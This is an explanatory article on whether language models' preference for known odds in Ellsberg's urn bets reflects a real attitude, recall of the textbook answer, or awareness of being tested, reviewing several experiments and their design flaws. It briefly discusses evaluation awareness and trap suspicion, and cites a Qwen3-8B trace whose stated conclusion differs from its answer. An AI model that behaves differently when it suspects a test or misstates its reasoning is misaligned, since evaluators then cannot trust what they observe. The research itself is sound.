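# Textbook recall and test awareness as rival explanations of ambiguity aversion in AI models

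## Ellsberg's bets and what a model's choice is meant to show

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known over unknown odds that no single set of probabilities can explain. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people since the early 1960s, usually by asking them to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Researchers now offer the same bets to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the models often choose the known odds, in some experiments almost every time. These choices could reflect a real attitude to unknown probabilities, which would also affect a model's advice on an investment or a medical treatment. But the urn problem and the usual human answer to it are famous, so a model may have learned that answer from its training text. It may also treat an odd question about urns as a test. Deciding between these explanations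 requires knowing what the bets can show about any chooser, human or not.

### Risk and ambiguity

A bet on a fair roulette wheel involves risk because the gambler knows the probability of each outcome but not which one will occur. Under ambiguity, the probabilities are missing or only partly specified. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) makes the same distinction, and the economist Frank Knight made a similar one in 1921. The American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg introduced this sense of the word "ambiguity" in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). His examples included the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

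Many theorists of the time doubted that the distinction affected behaviour. Someone who doesn't know the odds can still guess them and bet accordingly, and an observer can infer the guess from the bets. If a woman would rather stake a $100 prize on rain tomorrow than on heads in a fair coin toss, she presumably thinks the chance of rain is above one half. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage built a theory on this idea, proving that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as though maximising expected utility. Such a person gives each event a single probability, with the probabilities summing to 1, and each outcome a utility, a number for how much they value it. They multiply each utility by the probability of getting it, add up the products, and take the bet with the highest total.

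### Two urns, and why both colours matter

Ellsberg meant his two-urn problem as a challenge to this theory. The known urn holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but the chooser has no information about the mix, which could include anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. Drawing the winning colour pays $100, and drawing the other colour pays nothing. The chooser says which urn she would rather draw from if red wins and, separately, which she would rather draw from if black wins.

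Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care whether they bet on red or black within either urn, but they preferred the known urn whether the winning color was red or black. This is the Ellsberg pattern. A small minority preferred the unknown urn in both cases. Ellsberg collected the answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and several came from leading economists who knew the theory. Savage was among those who, on reflection, stuck to choices that violated his own axioms.

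A choice for one colour alone would not have shown ambiguity aversion. Suppose a woman takes the known urn when only red can win. She may believe that the unknown urn holds 40 red balls and 60 black ones. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, betting on red has an expected utility of 0.4 from the unknown urn and 0.5 from the known one, so she would take the known urn even without any dislike of ambiguity. With the same belief, betting on black has an expected utility of 0.6 from the unknown urn, so she should choose that urn when only black can win. Taking the known urn both times would require red and black each to have a probability below one half, which is impossible in an urn that contains only those two colours.

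*Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (Sozzo, 2019) reports a test in which 200 people answered both questions. Of these, 158 chose the known urn both times and 26 chose the unknown urn both times. The remaining 16 switched urns with the colour, as someone would who guessed that the unknown urn held more of one colour. A questionnaire that asked only about red would have counted 164 people as ambiguity averse, six of them wrongly. That error is small among people, but nobody knows in advance how large it would be for a language model. A model might answer as if urns in puzzles usually hold few red balls, and it would then repeat that guess in sample after sample.

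Risk aversion does not explain the pattern either, though people who show the pattern often think it does. Every bet here pays $100 or nothing, so the better bet is the one with the higher probability of winning, however strongly the chooser dislikes risk. No probability of drawing a given colour from the unknown urn makes the known urn the better bet for both colours.

### Three colours in one urn

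Ellsberg's other, more famous problem uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chooser first picks between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet on red-or-yellow and a bet on black-or-yellow.

| Bet | If red | If black | If yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
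| Red-or-yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black-or-yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) report in their survey, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, that the typical chooser prefers red to black and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. In each pair, the preferred bet is the one with a definite chance of winning. To show the contradiction between these preferences, we write P(black) for the probability the chooser gives to a black ball.

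- Red wins with probability 1/3. Preferring red to black therefore implies that P(black) is below 1/3.
- Black-or-yellow wins with probability 2/3. Red-or-yellow wins unless the ball is black, so its probability is 1 − P(black). Preferring black-or-yellow implies that 2/3 is greater than 1 − P(black), and hence that P(black) is above 1/3.

The probability of drawing black cannot be both below and above 1/3. Here too, either choice alone would be consistent with some estimate of that probability. Somebody who guesses that the urn holds 20 black and 40 yellow balls will bet on red over black, because there are 30 red balls and only 20 black ones. But she will then also bet on red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow, because 70 balls are red or yellow and only 60 are black or yellow, so her two choices are consistent.

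The problem also isolates the axiom being violated. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow pays $100 instead of nothing in both bets. Savage's "sure-thing principle" holds that a payoff common to both options should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow.

### A rule that produces the pattern

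Ellsberg pointed out that simple pessimism about payoffs cannot explain people's choices here, because the worst payoff of every bet is $0. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule, maxmin expected utility, that applies the pessimism to the probabilities instead. The chooser considers a set of admissible probabilities, calculates each bet's expected utility under every one of them, and takes the bet whose lowest expected utility is highest.

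In the three-colour problem, suppose she allows every value of P(black) from 0 to 2/3, again with utilities of 1 and 0. Red is always worth 1/3. Black is worth 0 at worst, when the urn has no black balls. Red-or-yellow is worth 1/3 at worst, when it has no yellow balls, and black-or-yellow is always worth 2/3. If she consistently chooses the bet with the better worst case, she takes red over black and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, which is the Ellsberg pattern.

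She makes the same two choices, by narrower margins, even if she considers only mixes with 25 to 35 black balls. Ellsberg favoured a moderate account of this kind, in which people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimate, rather than expecting the worst. Several other theories of ambiguity aversion compete with maxmin, which is the standard example because one can do the calculations by hand.

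### Breaking ties

In Ellsberg's two-urn bets, someone who is indifferent between the urns can appear ambiguity averse. Suppose a man thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn. Each urn then gives him a 0.5 chance of winning on either colour, so he is indifferent. If the form has no box for indifference, he must choose an urn for each bet and may well choose the known one both times. Those choices fit his beliefs, because a probability of exactly one half satisfies "no more than one half" for both red and black. Sozzo's questionnaire had no such box, so some of the 158 may have been indifferent. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, remark that even a strict follower of probability theory could be forgiven for using the known number of balls as a tie-breaker.

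A small bonus for betting on the unknown urn separates indifference from aversion. Suppose the known urn pays $100 and the unknown urn pays $105. Someone who was indifferent at equal prizes now takes the unknown urn, which offers the same chance of a larger prize. Anyone who still takes the known urn for both colours is giving up money to avoid the unknown odds, and no estimate of those odds can justify both choices. The bonus must stay small because a large one can hide a real aversion. For example, a maxmin chooser who values money in proportion to its amount, and who admits a probability as low as 0.4 for each colour, would switch to the unknown urn once its prize passed $125. Oechssler and Roomets got the same effect by changing the number of marbles. Their three-colour urn held 30 marbles, and in one version 9 of them had the known colour instead of 10. The other 21 came in two colours,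 or 10.5 of each assuming an even split, so someone indifferent to ambiguity had a reason to bet on an unknown colour.

Asking one person about both colours causes a problem when the experimenter pays out only one of the bets, picked at random. Someone who chooses the unknown urn for both red and black then wins with probability one half whatever the mix, because the random payment averages the two chances. (Howard Raiffa's coin-flip argument of 1961 uses similar arithmetic.) A person who dislikes ambiguity can therefore still choose the unknown urn. *Randomize at your own Risk* cites several theoretical papers which argue that this way of paying makes ambiguity aversion impossible to observe. Oechssler and Roomets asked each participant a single question for this reason. With a language model, the experimenter can easily avoid the problem by asking about each colour in a separate conversation,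 with no memory carried over between them.

### How people choose

Oechssler and Roomets also collected the results of earlier urn experiments, 40 in their working paper and 39 in the version later published. The median share of participants who counted as ambiguity averse was about 59% and the mean was 57%, with a range from 8% to 93%. In the experiments that tested for a strict preference, with a bonus or some similar device, the average was 51%. The share was lower still, around 40%, among their own participants, who faced the tie-breaking marbles and made a single decision. Roughly a quarter of them chose the ambiguous colour against the odds.

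Slightly more than half of people avoid ambiguity, and the figure depends a good deal on the experiment's design. Five experiments in the survey paid no money, so they are the closest human parallel to a question typed to a model. In those five, the share of people who avoided ambiguity ranged from 34% to somewhere between 59% and 74%. A model that chooses the known urn in nearly every response is not reproducing the results of a typical group of people.

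### How researchers put the bets to a model

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used a representative procedure in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They gave sixteen classic questions from the psychology of judgement and choice to twelve models, all since superseded. A program sent the model a text prompt for each question, with general instructions first, then a fixed answer format, then the question as psychologists had originally designed it for people. The model returned its choice, a confidence score between 0 and 1, a brief explanation and a label classing its reasoning as intuitive or analytical. Where the human experiment compared one person's answers across several scenarios, the researchers put all the scenarios into one prompt and told the model to treat each separately.

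For their main results, Bini and colleagues asked each model every question 100 times and counted each repetition as one participant. The answers can differ because a model generates text partly at random. Bini and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.5. At zero the output is in principle the same every time, and higher values make it vary more.

Counting a model's repeated answers as separate participants is convenient, but it changes what the percentage measures. If 59 people in 100 take the known urn, the figure shows how a population divides, whereas 59 runs in 100 show how strongly one model leans towards that answer at a given temperature. A hundred identical answers may carry little more information than the first, so variety has to come from changing the wording, the sums of money, the colours or the model.

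The model also wins no money, and its "preference" is a regularity in the text it produces. Ellsberg's own questions were hypothetical too, which makes this less of an objection to the method. He even saw an advantage in hypothetical bets, because real ones would introduce distractions such as a fondness for one colour. But without a real bet, the experiment depends entirely on the wording of the prompt.

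The sample urn prompt in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) can't distinguish ambiguity aversion from other reasons for choosing the known urn. The model chose between a known urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an unknown urn with 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. A red ball from either urn won $30, and the model had to reply with only the text of one option. The study varied the prize and the wording, and measured ambiguity aversion as the share of answers that chose the known urn, which was close to 100% for most of the models tested. But only red could win, so a model that expected few red balls in the unknown urn would have scored as fully averse. A model that rated the urns equal would have scored the same if it broke the tie towards the urn with stated numbers, since the prizes were equal and it had no way to express indifference.

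In that experiment, a small model, Olmo3-7B Instruct, seemed at first to be neutral about ambiguity. Tak and colleagues had shuffled the order of the options, which helped show that the model was choosing mostly by position. A score near 50% can therefore come from a model that is not responding to the content of the bet.

### Three explanations of the same choice

Suppose a better experiment fixes these problems, and a model still chooses the known urn whichever colour wins, even when offered a small bonus to choose the unknown one. At least three explanations would fit this behaviour.

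- The model may have a real attitude to ambiguity, which lowers the value it gives to any bet with missing odds, including bets unlike anything in its training text.
- The choice may be textbook recall, meaning that it comes from what the model learned in training about the published or expected answer to Ellsberg's experiment.
- The model may be reacting to a belief that somebody is testing it (evaluation awareness) or, more narrowly, that whoever set the task has arranged it to catch the model out (trap suspicion).

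Offering bets on both colours does little to rule out recall, because the published answer already covers both. It may not rule out suspicion of a trap either. A chooser who thinks the experimenter has stocked the unknown urn against her will expect few red balls when red wins and few black balls when black wins. If the two questions come in separate conversations, they concern two different urns as far as the model can tell, so the two beliefs do not conflict. The model's choices would then match the Ellsberg pattern without any aversion to ambiguity.

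Ellsberg raised this worry in 1961, noting that a subject can always ask how likely it is that the experimenter has rigged the urn. To remove the suspicion, Oechssler and Roomets used a machine to set the mix. Balls bounced down a board of nails that the participants had hammered in, so not even the experimenters could know the proportions beforehand. About as many people avoided the ambiguous colours as in a control group for whom a person could have fixed the mix. Fear of a rigged urn is therefore probably not the main cause of ambiguity aversion in people. Few experiments have used ambiguity problems to examine suspicion or recall in models, and most of the relevant evidence comes from other kinds of task.

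## The case that models have a real attitude to ambiguity

A language model learns everything it does in training, so a preference for known odds can be real even if it came from human writing. Likewise, a woman whose father taught her never to invest in anything she can't assess has a real attitude to ambiguity, and it will affect her choice when a broker offers her a kind of fund her father never heard of. An attitude counts as real if it governs new choices. If a model marks down options with missing odds when it compares suppliers or medical treatments, and not only when it reads about urns, then anyone relying on its advice has to take that attitude into account, whatever its origin. This standard concerns only behaviour, so the model need not feel uneasy about the unknown urn or run any particular calculation.

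### The question on which four models agreed

Bini and colleagues gave models Ellsberg's two-urn problem with a $20 prize. Each model chose an urn for a bet on red and then for a bet on black, so its answers could show the full Ellsberg pattern. The study's four leading models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, each chose the known urn for both colours in all 100 runs.

The study had five other questions about preferences. The table shows how often each model gave the answer most common among people.

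| Usual human pattern | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion: take the known urn for both colours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Diminishing sensitivity: take a sure gain, but gamble to avoid a sure loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Loss aversion: refuse an even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Probability weighting: prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 to $5, but a sure $5 loss to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
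| Narrow framing: cross town to save $5 on a $15 item but not on a $125 one | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hyperbolic discounting: prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but wait the extra day when both are a month off | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The ambiguity question was the only one of the study's sixteen on which all four models gave the human answer every time. But all twelve models in the study are old, released between 2022 and 2024, and the four in the table date from 2023 and 2024. For the other eight, which are smaller or older, Bini and colleagues published results for individual questions only as bar charts without percentages.

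The other rows of the table support the case for a real attitude. Loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting are also textbook findings, but GPT-4 never showed either. A model that only reproduced famous facts about people should have shown both.

A defender of textbook recall can answer that the literature treats these findings differently. Writers usually present impatience that fades with distance as a mistake, but the preference for known odds has had serious defenders from the start. As *From Insurance to Urns* (Helzner, 2026) points out, Ellsberg himself argued that the typical answers were a reasonable response to poorly specified odds. A model that had learned the literature's judgments as well as its data could therefore give the human answer about urns and the "rational" answer about waiting for money. This reply is plausible, but it could fit almost any mixture of answers.

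Bini and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers with instructions. If a model were only playing the role of a typical participant, giving it a different role should change its answers a lot. Telling the models to think as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only 4.3 percentage points, averaged over all twelve models. Telling them to think as ordinary retail investors lowered it by 3.9 points. Such small changes look more like evidence of a settled disposition than of a role, although the averages cover six questions and the effect on ambiguity alone could have been larger or smaller.

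Another instruction had a much bigger effect, but it made the answers less rational. Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper on how people misjudge risky choices, and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. On the first three risk questions, rational answers fell by about 29 points compared with the plain rational-investor instruction. Human-like answers rose by about 20 points, though this result is less certain. Bini and colleagues attribute the change to information overload. But the summary could also have pulled the models' answers towards the published pattern, even though the instruction was to resist it. None of the three questions involved ambiguity.

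### The order of the options

A simpler explanation of the 400 identical answers is that the known urn was listed first in both bets, as option R1 for red and option B1 for black. A model that always picked the first option would have produced a perfect Ellsberg pattern regardless of the odds.

Newer models do have habits like this. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models investment choices in June 2026. Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies, and the model replied with a single letter. The probabilities were in effect given, so the experiment tested attitudes to risk rather than ambiguity. Some prompts offered two identical portfolios. On an index where 1 means that a model treats the two alike, GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet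 scored 0.000, so both picked almost entirely by position. Six of the seven models with publicly released weights leaned towards the first option.

Position mattered little when the portfolios clearly differed. All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, whatever its position. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the habit of choosing by position has no economic consequence, because it determines the choice only when the options are the same. But it could determine the result of an urn experiment, because a model that is indifferent between the urns might choose by position alone.

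Asking every question twice, with the options swapped, separates a preference for the known urn from a habit of picking option A. Suppose a model picks A in 95% of runs when A is the known urn and in 80% when A is the unknown urn. The odds in favour of A are 19 to 1 in the first case and 4 to 1 in the second, with natural logarithms of 2.94 and 1.39. The habit of picking A adds the same amount to both logarithms, while a preference for the known urn adds to the first and subtracts the same amount from the second. Half the difference, 0.78, is therefore due to the urn. If position had no influence, the model would choose the known urn about 69% of the time, not the 95% that the first arrangement alone would suggest.

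Tak and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, so position can't explain the near-unanimous choices they found. But only red could win in their test, so the models might have expected few red balls in the unknown urn. Bini and colleagues' prompt largely rules out that explanation, because it also offered a bet on black.

Each study thus covers the other's main gap. Without ambiguity aversion, the two results could still be explained separately, if Bini's models chose options by position and Tak's models expected few red balls. A dislike of missing odds explains both results. The argument would be stronger if the two studies had used the same models, but they share only the Llama family, in different versions.

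### Ties

In both studies, the models may have had no aversion to ambiguity, but rated the urns equal and broken every tie by choosing the one with stated numbers. Neither study can rule this out, because neither offered a bonus for choosing the unknown urn.

A model that favoured known odds only to break ties would do almost no harm as an adviser, because it would recommend the option with unknown odds if that option offered even one dollar more. A model with a real aversion would turn down better prospects because their odds were unknown.

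A chooser could keep taking the known urn despite a small bonus on the unknown one without disliking ambiguity as such. Helzner describes a reading of Ellsberg's problem by the philosopher Isaac Levi, on which the chooser has no complete ranking of the bets. She regards neither bet as better, but she doesn't regard them as equally good either. An extra dollar would break a tie between equally good bets, but it need not settle a comparison she can't make. In practice, this may differ little from aversion, because both kinds of chooser would forgo money to avoid unknown odds.

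### Ambiguity aversion without the usual company

The models Tak and colleagues tested generally did not behave like people, which makes their near-complete preference for the known urn more striking. They mainly tested Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and let it reason at length before answering. Its choices between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds closely followed expected value, the average payoff. It took stated probabilities almost at face value and showed little sign of loss aversion.

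Qwen3-4B also reversed one of the best-known human patterns, in which people ask more for an object they own than they would usually pay to get it. For mugs, notebooks and similar items, the model's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89. If it avoided unknown odds only because it imitated people, it's hard to see why it would imitate them so completely for urns but not for mugs or losses.

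The reason could be that the two-urn bet is famous. Nearly every account of ambiguity uses it, while a list of even bets with gains and losses between $5 and $14 resembles no single published problem. Tak and colleagues suggest something similar about the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split and leave both with nothing. Most of their models reproduced the effects of emotion on the game, and they note that it is widely studied and that the training data probably represent the human results well.

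The model's sensitivity to expected value also makes tie-breaking more likely. It could evaluate ordinary gambles correctly and then use whatever rule it has for ties when it rates two urns equal.

### Raising the prize and changing the mood

If aversion comes in degrees, its strength might vary with the circumstances. Some research finds that people become more averse to ambiguity as the stakes rise. Tak and colleagues therefore varied the prize and fitted a straight line to the share of choices that went to the known urn. When that share is already close to 100%, a larger prize can't raise it much.

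If a model chose the known urn more often as the stakes rose, that would not show that it was averse to ambiguity. A model with no such aversion could believe that 45% of the balls in the unknown urn are red, compared with 50% in the known urn, and could choose the better bet more reliably when the difference in expected payoff is larger. If red wins, the known urn is worth 50 cents more with a $10 prize and $5 more with a $100 prize. Under a standard formula for noisy choice, in which each dollar of difference adds 1 to the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better bet, the model would take the known urn 62% of the time at $10 and 99% of the time at $100.

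Tak and colleagues also tried to induce sadness in the models, because research on people suggests that sadness weakens ambiguity aversion. They either instructed a model to act out the emotion or used steering, which adds a pattern associated with sad text directly to the model's internal activity while it generates its answer. The instruction made Qwen3-4B choose the known urn slightly more often, but steering made it do so less often, as the research on people would predict. Stronger steering had a larger effect. The reasoning version of Olmo3-7B also moved towards neutrality under steering, while the larger Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

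This gradual change is some of the more interesting evidence for an attitude, because an answer copied from a textbook would not obviously weaken by degrees as steering made the model "sadder". But in the gambles with stated odds, strong steering also made Qwen3-4B less responsive to expected value. If a steered model understands the question less well and the options are in random order, it will drift towards choosing each urn half the time, which looks the same as a weakening aversion. Researchers could tell the two apart by adding a clearly worse urn, such as one with 10 red balls in 50, and checking that the steered model still avoids it.

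The models' written reasoning is an unreliable way to settle such questions. Tak and colleagues reproduce a case in which Qwen3-8B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. The model wrote that it had no personal preferences, that it couldn't receive money, and that the user might be testing it, and it concluded that it should respond "Indifferent". It then answered B, the $30 option.

### Why larger models answer more like people

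Bini and colleagues found that, across the six preference questions, newer large models gave human-like answers about 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors did. Large models also gave them about 21 points more often than smaller models of the same generation, but this difference was not statistically significant. Size had a clearer effect on rational answers, which large models gave more than 30 points less often than smaller ones. On the ten questions about beliefs, such as whether tails becomes more likely after heads, newer and larger models gave more rational answers.

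Bini and colleagues suggest that the shift in preferences comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that adjusts a model towards answers people rate highly. If raters like prudent advice, a model could learn a general habit of prudence that extends to choices it has never seen, which would be a real attitude by the standard above. Bini and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

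Better memory would produce the same trend, because a large model can retain more of the research literature than a small one. The literature contains a correct answer to a question about coin tosses, so a model that remembers it becomes more rational. A question about tastes has no correct answer in the same sense, and the fact that writers repeat most often is what people chose, which makes a model with a good memory more human-like. Since both accounts predict that preferences and beliefs will move in opposite directions, the trend does not favour either. It also combines six preference questions and might look different for ambiguity alone.

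### Choices with no published answer

Remembering a famous answer helps a model little with a problem that nobody has written about, so consistent behaviour on such problems would be better evidence of an attitude. Most evidence of this kind comes from tasks that don't test attitudes to ambiguity.

In one such task, Bini and colleagues showed six models 1,000 charts of share prices and asked how much of a fixed sum they would invest in each. People tend to invest more when the most eye-catching movements in a chart are gains. The larger models followed this pattern more closely than the smaller ones did, and no textbook lists the right responses to these charts. But on the main measure, only Claude 3 Opus clearly invested as people do. The smaller GPT and Gemini models leaned slightly against the human pattern, and the larger ones came closer to ignoring whether the eye-catching movements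 were gains.

The portfolio experiment gives firmer support, though it too tests risk rather than ambiguity. Buchanan and Foster drew their options from a grid of 170 portfolios, which allows more than 14,000 pairings. They scored each portfolio as its expected return minus a penalty of β times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation. A positive β means risk aversion, and all twelve models had one, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. For the seven models whose internal scores they could read directly, this formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation.

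The size of β affects which portfolio a model chooses. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 25%. A model with a β of 0.003 scores them at 4.6 and 5.9 and chooses the second. A model with a β of 0.011 scores them at 3.6 and 0.4 and chooses the first. Differences this regular across hundreds of arbitrary pairings can't come from memory of particular answers. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model towards risk attitudes they had picked in advance, and its choices closely matched those targets, so training can give a model something that works like an economic preference. This doesn't show that ordinary training has given models an attitude to missing probabilities.

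A model also doesn't necessarily have the same attitude in every setting. Buchanan and Foster made their models answer immediately with one letter, and found the Qwen3 models mildly risk averse. Tak and colleagues let a Qwen3 model reason first, and found it close to risk neutral. The tasks differed in other ways too, but an urn experiment should probably report results with and without reasoning.

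Another approach is to keep the structure of a known problem and change its setting. *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, by Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (*Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, 2025), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases, using both standard scenarios from the literature and versions rewritten around inventory and other business decisions. The models showed the human bias in almost half of the experiments, and their answers were notably consistent between the standard and business versions. We would expect this consistency from a disposition that does not depend on the familiar story. However, the finding describes the 18 biases as a whole, and a model may still recognise a classic problem after the story has changed.

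### What an expected-utility model cannot separate

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) explains why the most natural statistical method fails to show whether a model is averse to ambiguity, even with many choices to analyze.

The method assumes that the chooser maximises expected utility, but not perfectly. The parameter α measures how reliably the chooser picks the gamble with the higher expected utility. When α is zero, choices are random, and as α grows, they approach perfect maximisation. For two gambles, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first is α multiplied by the first's expected utility minus the second's.

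Suppose a language model chooses the known urn in 90% of runs when red wins, so the log odds of that choice are about 2.2. These log odds equal the difference in value between the urns multiplied by α, the model's sensitivity to that difference. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, the known urn is worth 0.5. The model may estimate that 40% of the balls in the unknown urn are red, which makes the difference 0.1 and α equal to 22. It may estimate that only 30% are red and choose more noisily, with a difference of 0.2 and an α of 11. Or it may have no estimate and follow the maxmin rule, with 40% red as the worst case it considers, which again gives a difference of 0.1 and an α of 22. All three possibilities produce the same 90% rate, so more runs of the same question could not distinguish them.

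Ambiguity aversion can therefore appear in the estimates as pessimistic beliefs about ambiguous gambles. Any aversion that such beliefs can't account for lowers the estimate of α, as if the AI model were choosing more randomly. Helzner concludes that this class of statistical model can't distinguish between a real attitude to ambiguity, distorted beliefs and noise.

Asking about both colours would normally help, because the probabilities of red and black in a two-colour urn can't both be 40%. The method loses this advantage because it attaches beliefs to the payoffs of each gamble rather than to the colours of the balls. Helzner's version could assign a separate pattern of beliefs to each of its 30 gambles. A bet on red and a bet on black from the same urn could then each have a 40% chance of winning, so the contradiction that Ellsberg relied on would never appear.

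Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using urn gambles that paid between $0 and $3. Eight of the gambles stated every ball count, twelve gave only limits for some colours, and ten left most of the urn unknown. Each model first wrote a short assessment of each gamble and later chose among two to four of them, making 300 choices at each of five temperature settings, where a higher temperature makes output more random. GPT-4o's estimated α, which reflects how reliably it picked the gamble with the highest estimated expected utility, fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. Claude's estimates varied without a clear trend.

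Neither result is evidence for or against ambiguity aversion, as Helzner states. The statistical model also passed its checks of fit, but this does not show that the language models were maximising expected utility, because a method that can treat aversion as part of a chooser's beliefs could fit an ambiguity-averse chooser just as well.

A real test needs a statistical model with a separate term for ambiguity attitude. Helzner suggests one that values a gamble at w times its lowest expected utility plus (1 − w) times its highest. Here w is the weight on the worst case, and a w above one half means aversion. Even in this model, different weights can give the same value if the chooser has different ranges of probabilities in mind. For example, a weight of 0.6 with a range from 0 to 1 gives a value of 0.4, and so does a weight of two-thirds with a range from 0.2 to 0.8.

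Stating the limits in the question reduces this problem. One of Helzner's urns holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red, at least 15 are black and at least 15 are yellow, so the chance of drawing black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. In another urn, the 60 balls that are not red could be any mixture of black and yellow, so the chance lies between 0 and 2/3. Both ranges have a midpoint of 1/3, and someone who splits the unknown balls evenly values a bet on black at 1/3 in either urn. Someone who gives the lowest chance a weight w of 0.6 and the highest a weight of 0.4 values the bet at 0.30 in the first urn and 0.27 in the second. An ambiguity-averse chooser should therefore value a bet on black or yellow less as the range widens. Helzner's analysis pooled the three kinds of gamble and left the comparison between them for future work.

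## The case that models repeat the textbook answer

A model that chooses the known odds in Ellsberg's bets may be repeating an answer from its training data. Books, lecture notes and articles have described the two urns for more than sixty years, often stating the typical choice a few lines below the problem. The experiments in which models chose the urn with known odds almost every time used Ellsberg's set-up or a very similar one.

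### Three kinds of recall

Textbook recall could work in at least three ways, and each would survive different changes to the problem.

- **Recall of the wording.** The prompt closely matches a passage in the training text, and the model continues it with the answer that followed there. New wording should stop this.
- **Recall of the result.** The model has learned that people prefer the urn with the stated mix, and it gives that answer even when the words are new. Turning the urns into jars and the dollars into euros would make no difference.
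- **An abstract script.** The model has learned what experiments on judgement usually show, which is that participants depart from the theory in a characteristic way. It then behaves like such a participant whenever a question looks like an experiment, even if nobody has ever published that question.

A script is hard to tell from a real attitude because both extend to new problems, but a script applies more narrowly. A model with a script would avoid unknown odds in anything that resembled a psychology study, but not when a hospital manager asked it to compare two suppliers. A model with a real attitude would avoid them in both cases.

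### The literature contains two answers

A model could recall the usual human choice, which is the known urn whether the bet is on red or black. It could instead recall the answer from expected-utility theory, under which someone who thinks red and black equally likely is indifferent between the urns.

Both answers can appear in a single passage. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) presents the two urns, notes that the same person may prefer the known urn for both colours, and shows that these preferences imply contradictory probabilities. Training on text like this exposes a model to both what people choose and why those choices conflict with the theory.

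Recall can therefore imitate either ambiguity aversion or neutrality. A model that repeats the human answer takes the known urn, while one that repeats the theory's answer reports indifference, or takes the unknown urn if it carries even a small bonus. An experimenter would conclude that the second model is neutral to ambiguity. Bini and colleagues scored answers as "human-like" or "rational" according to which of the two they matched, so recall could produce either score.

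The human finding is also less settled than it appears in most textbooks. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested individual people's choices against the full set of axioms behind Savage's theory. The choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were missing as when they were given, although rival theories had more room to improve on expected utility when they were missing. A model that had learned equally from all of this research would have no single result to repeat.

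The models' near-unanimity rules out one form of copying, in which a model learns how people divide and reproduces that division. Such a model would give the known urn a probability of 0.59 and, at a temperature of 1, choose it in about 59 runs out of 100. Bini and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and then rescales them to add up to 1. The known urn's share becomes 0.59² / (0.59² + 0.41²), or about 0.67. The model would still choose the unknown urn in roughly a third of its runs, but none of the four leading models did so even once. A figure close to 100% could arise either because the models are repeating the finding that most people prefer the known urn or because they have a firm attitude of their own.

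### Answers that stick to the wording

Recall of wording is the easiest kind to demonstrate, because an experimenter can change what a familiar text means while leaving it almost intact. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did this with 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies, sometimes altering a single letter. In one scenario, somebody cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, and the altered version changes "shame" to "shave". People's average rating rose from −2.9 to +0.5 on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.9 to −3.8.

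Across all 30 scenarios, the correlation between the ratings of the original and altered versions was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. The instructions included a warning that surprising words were intentional, which makes it less likely that the model took the changes for typing errors. Other models did better. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, changed its ratings by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.2 for people. All the models tested are now old.

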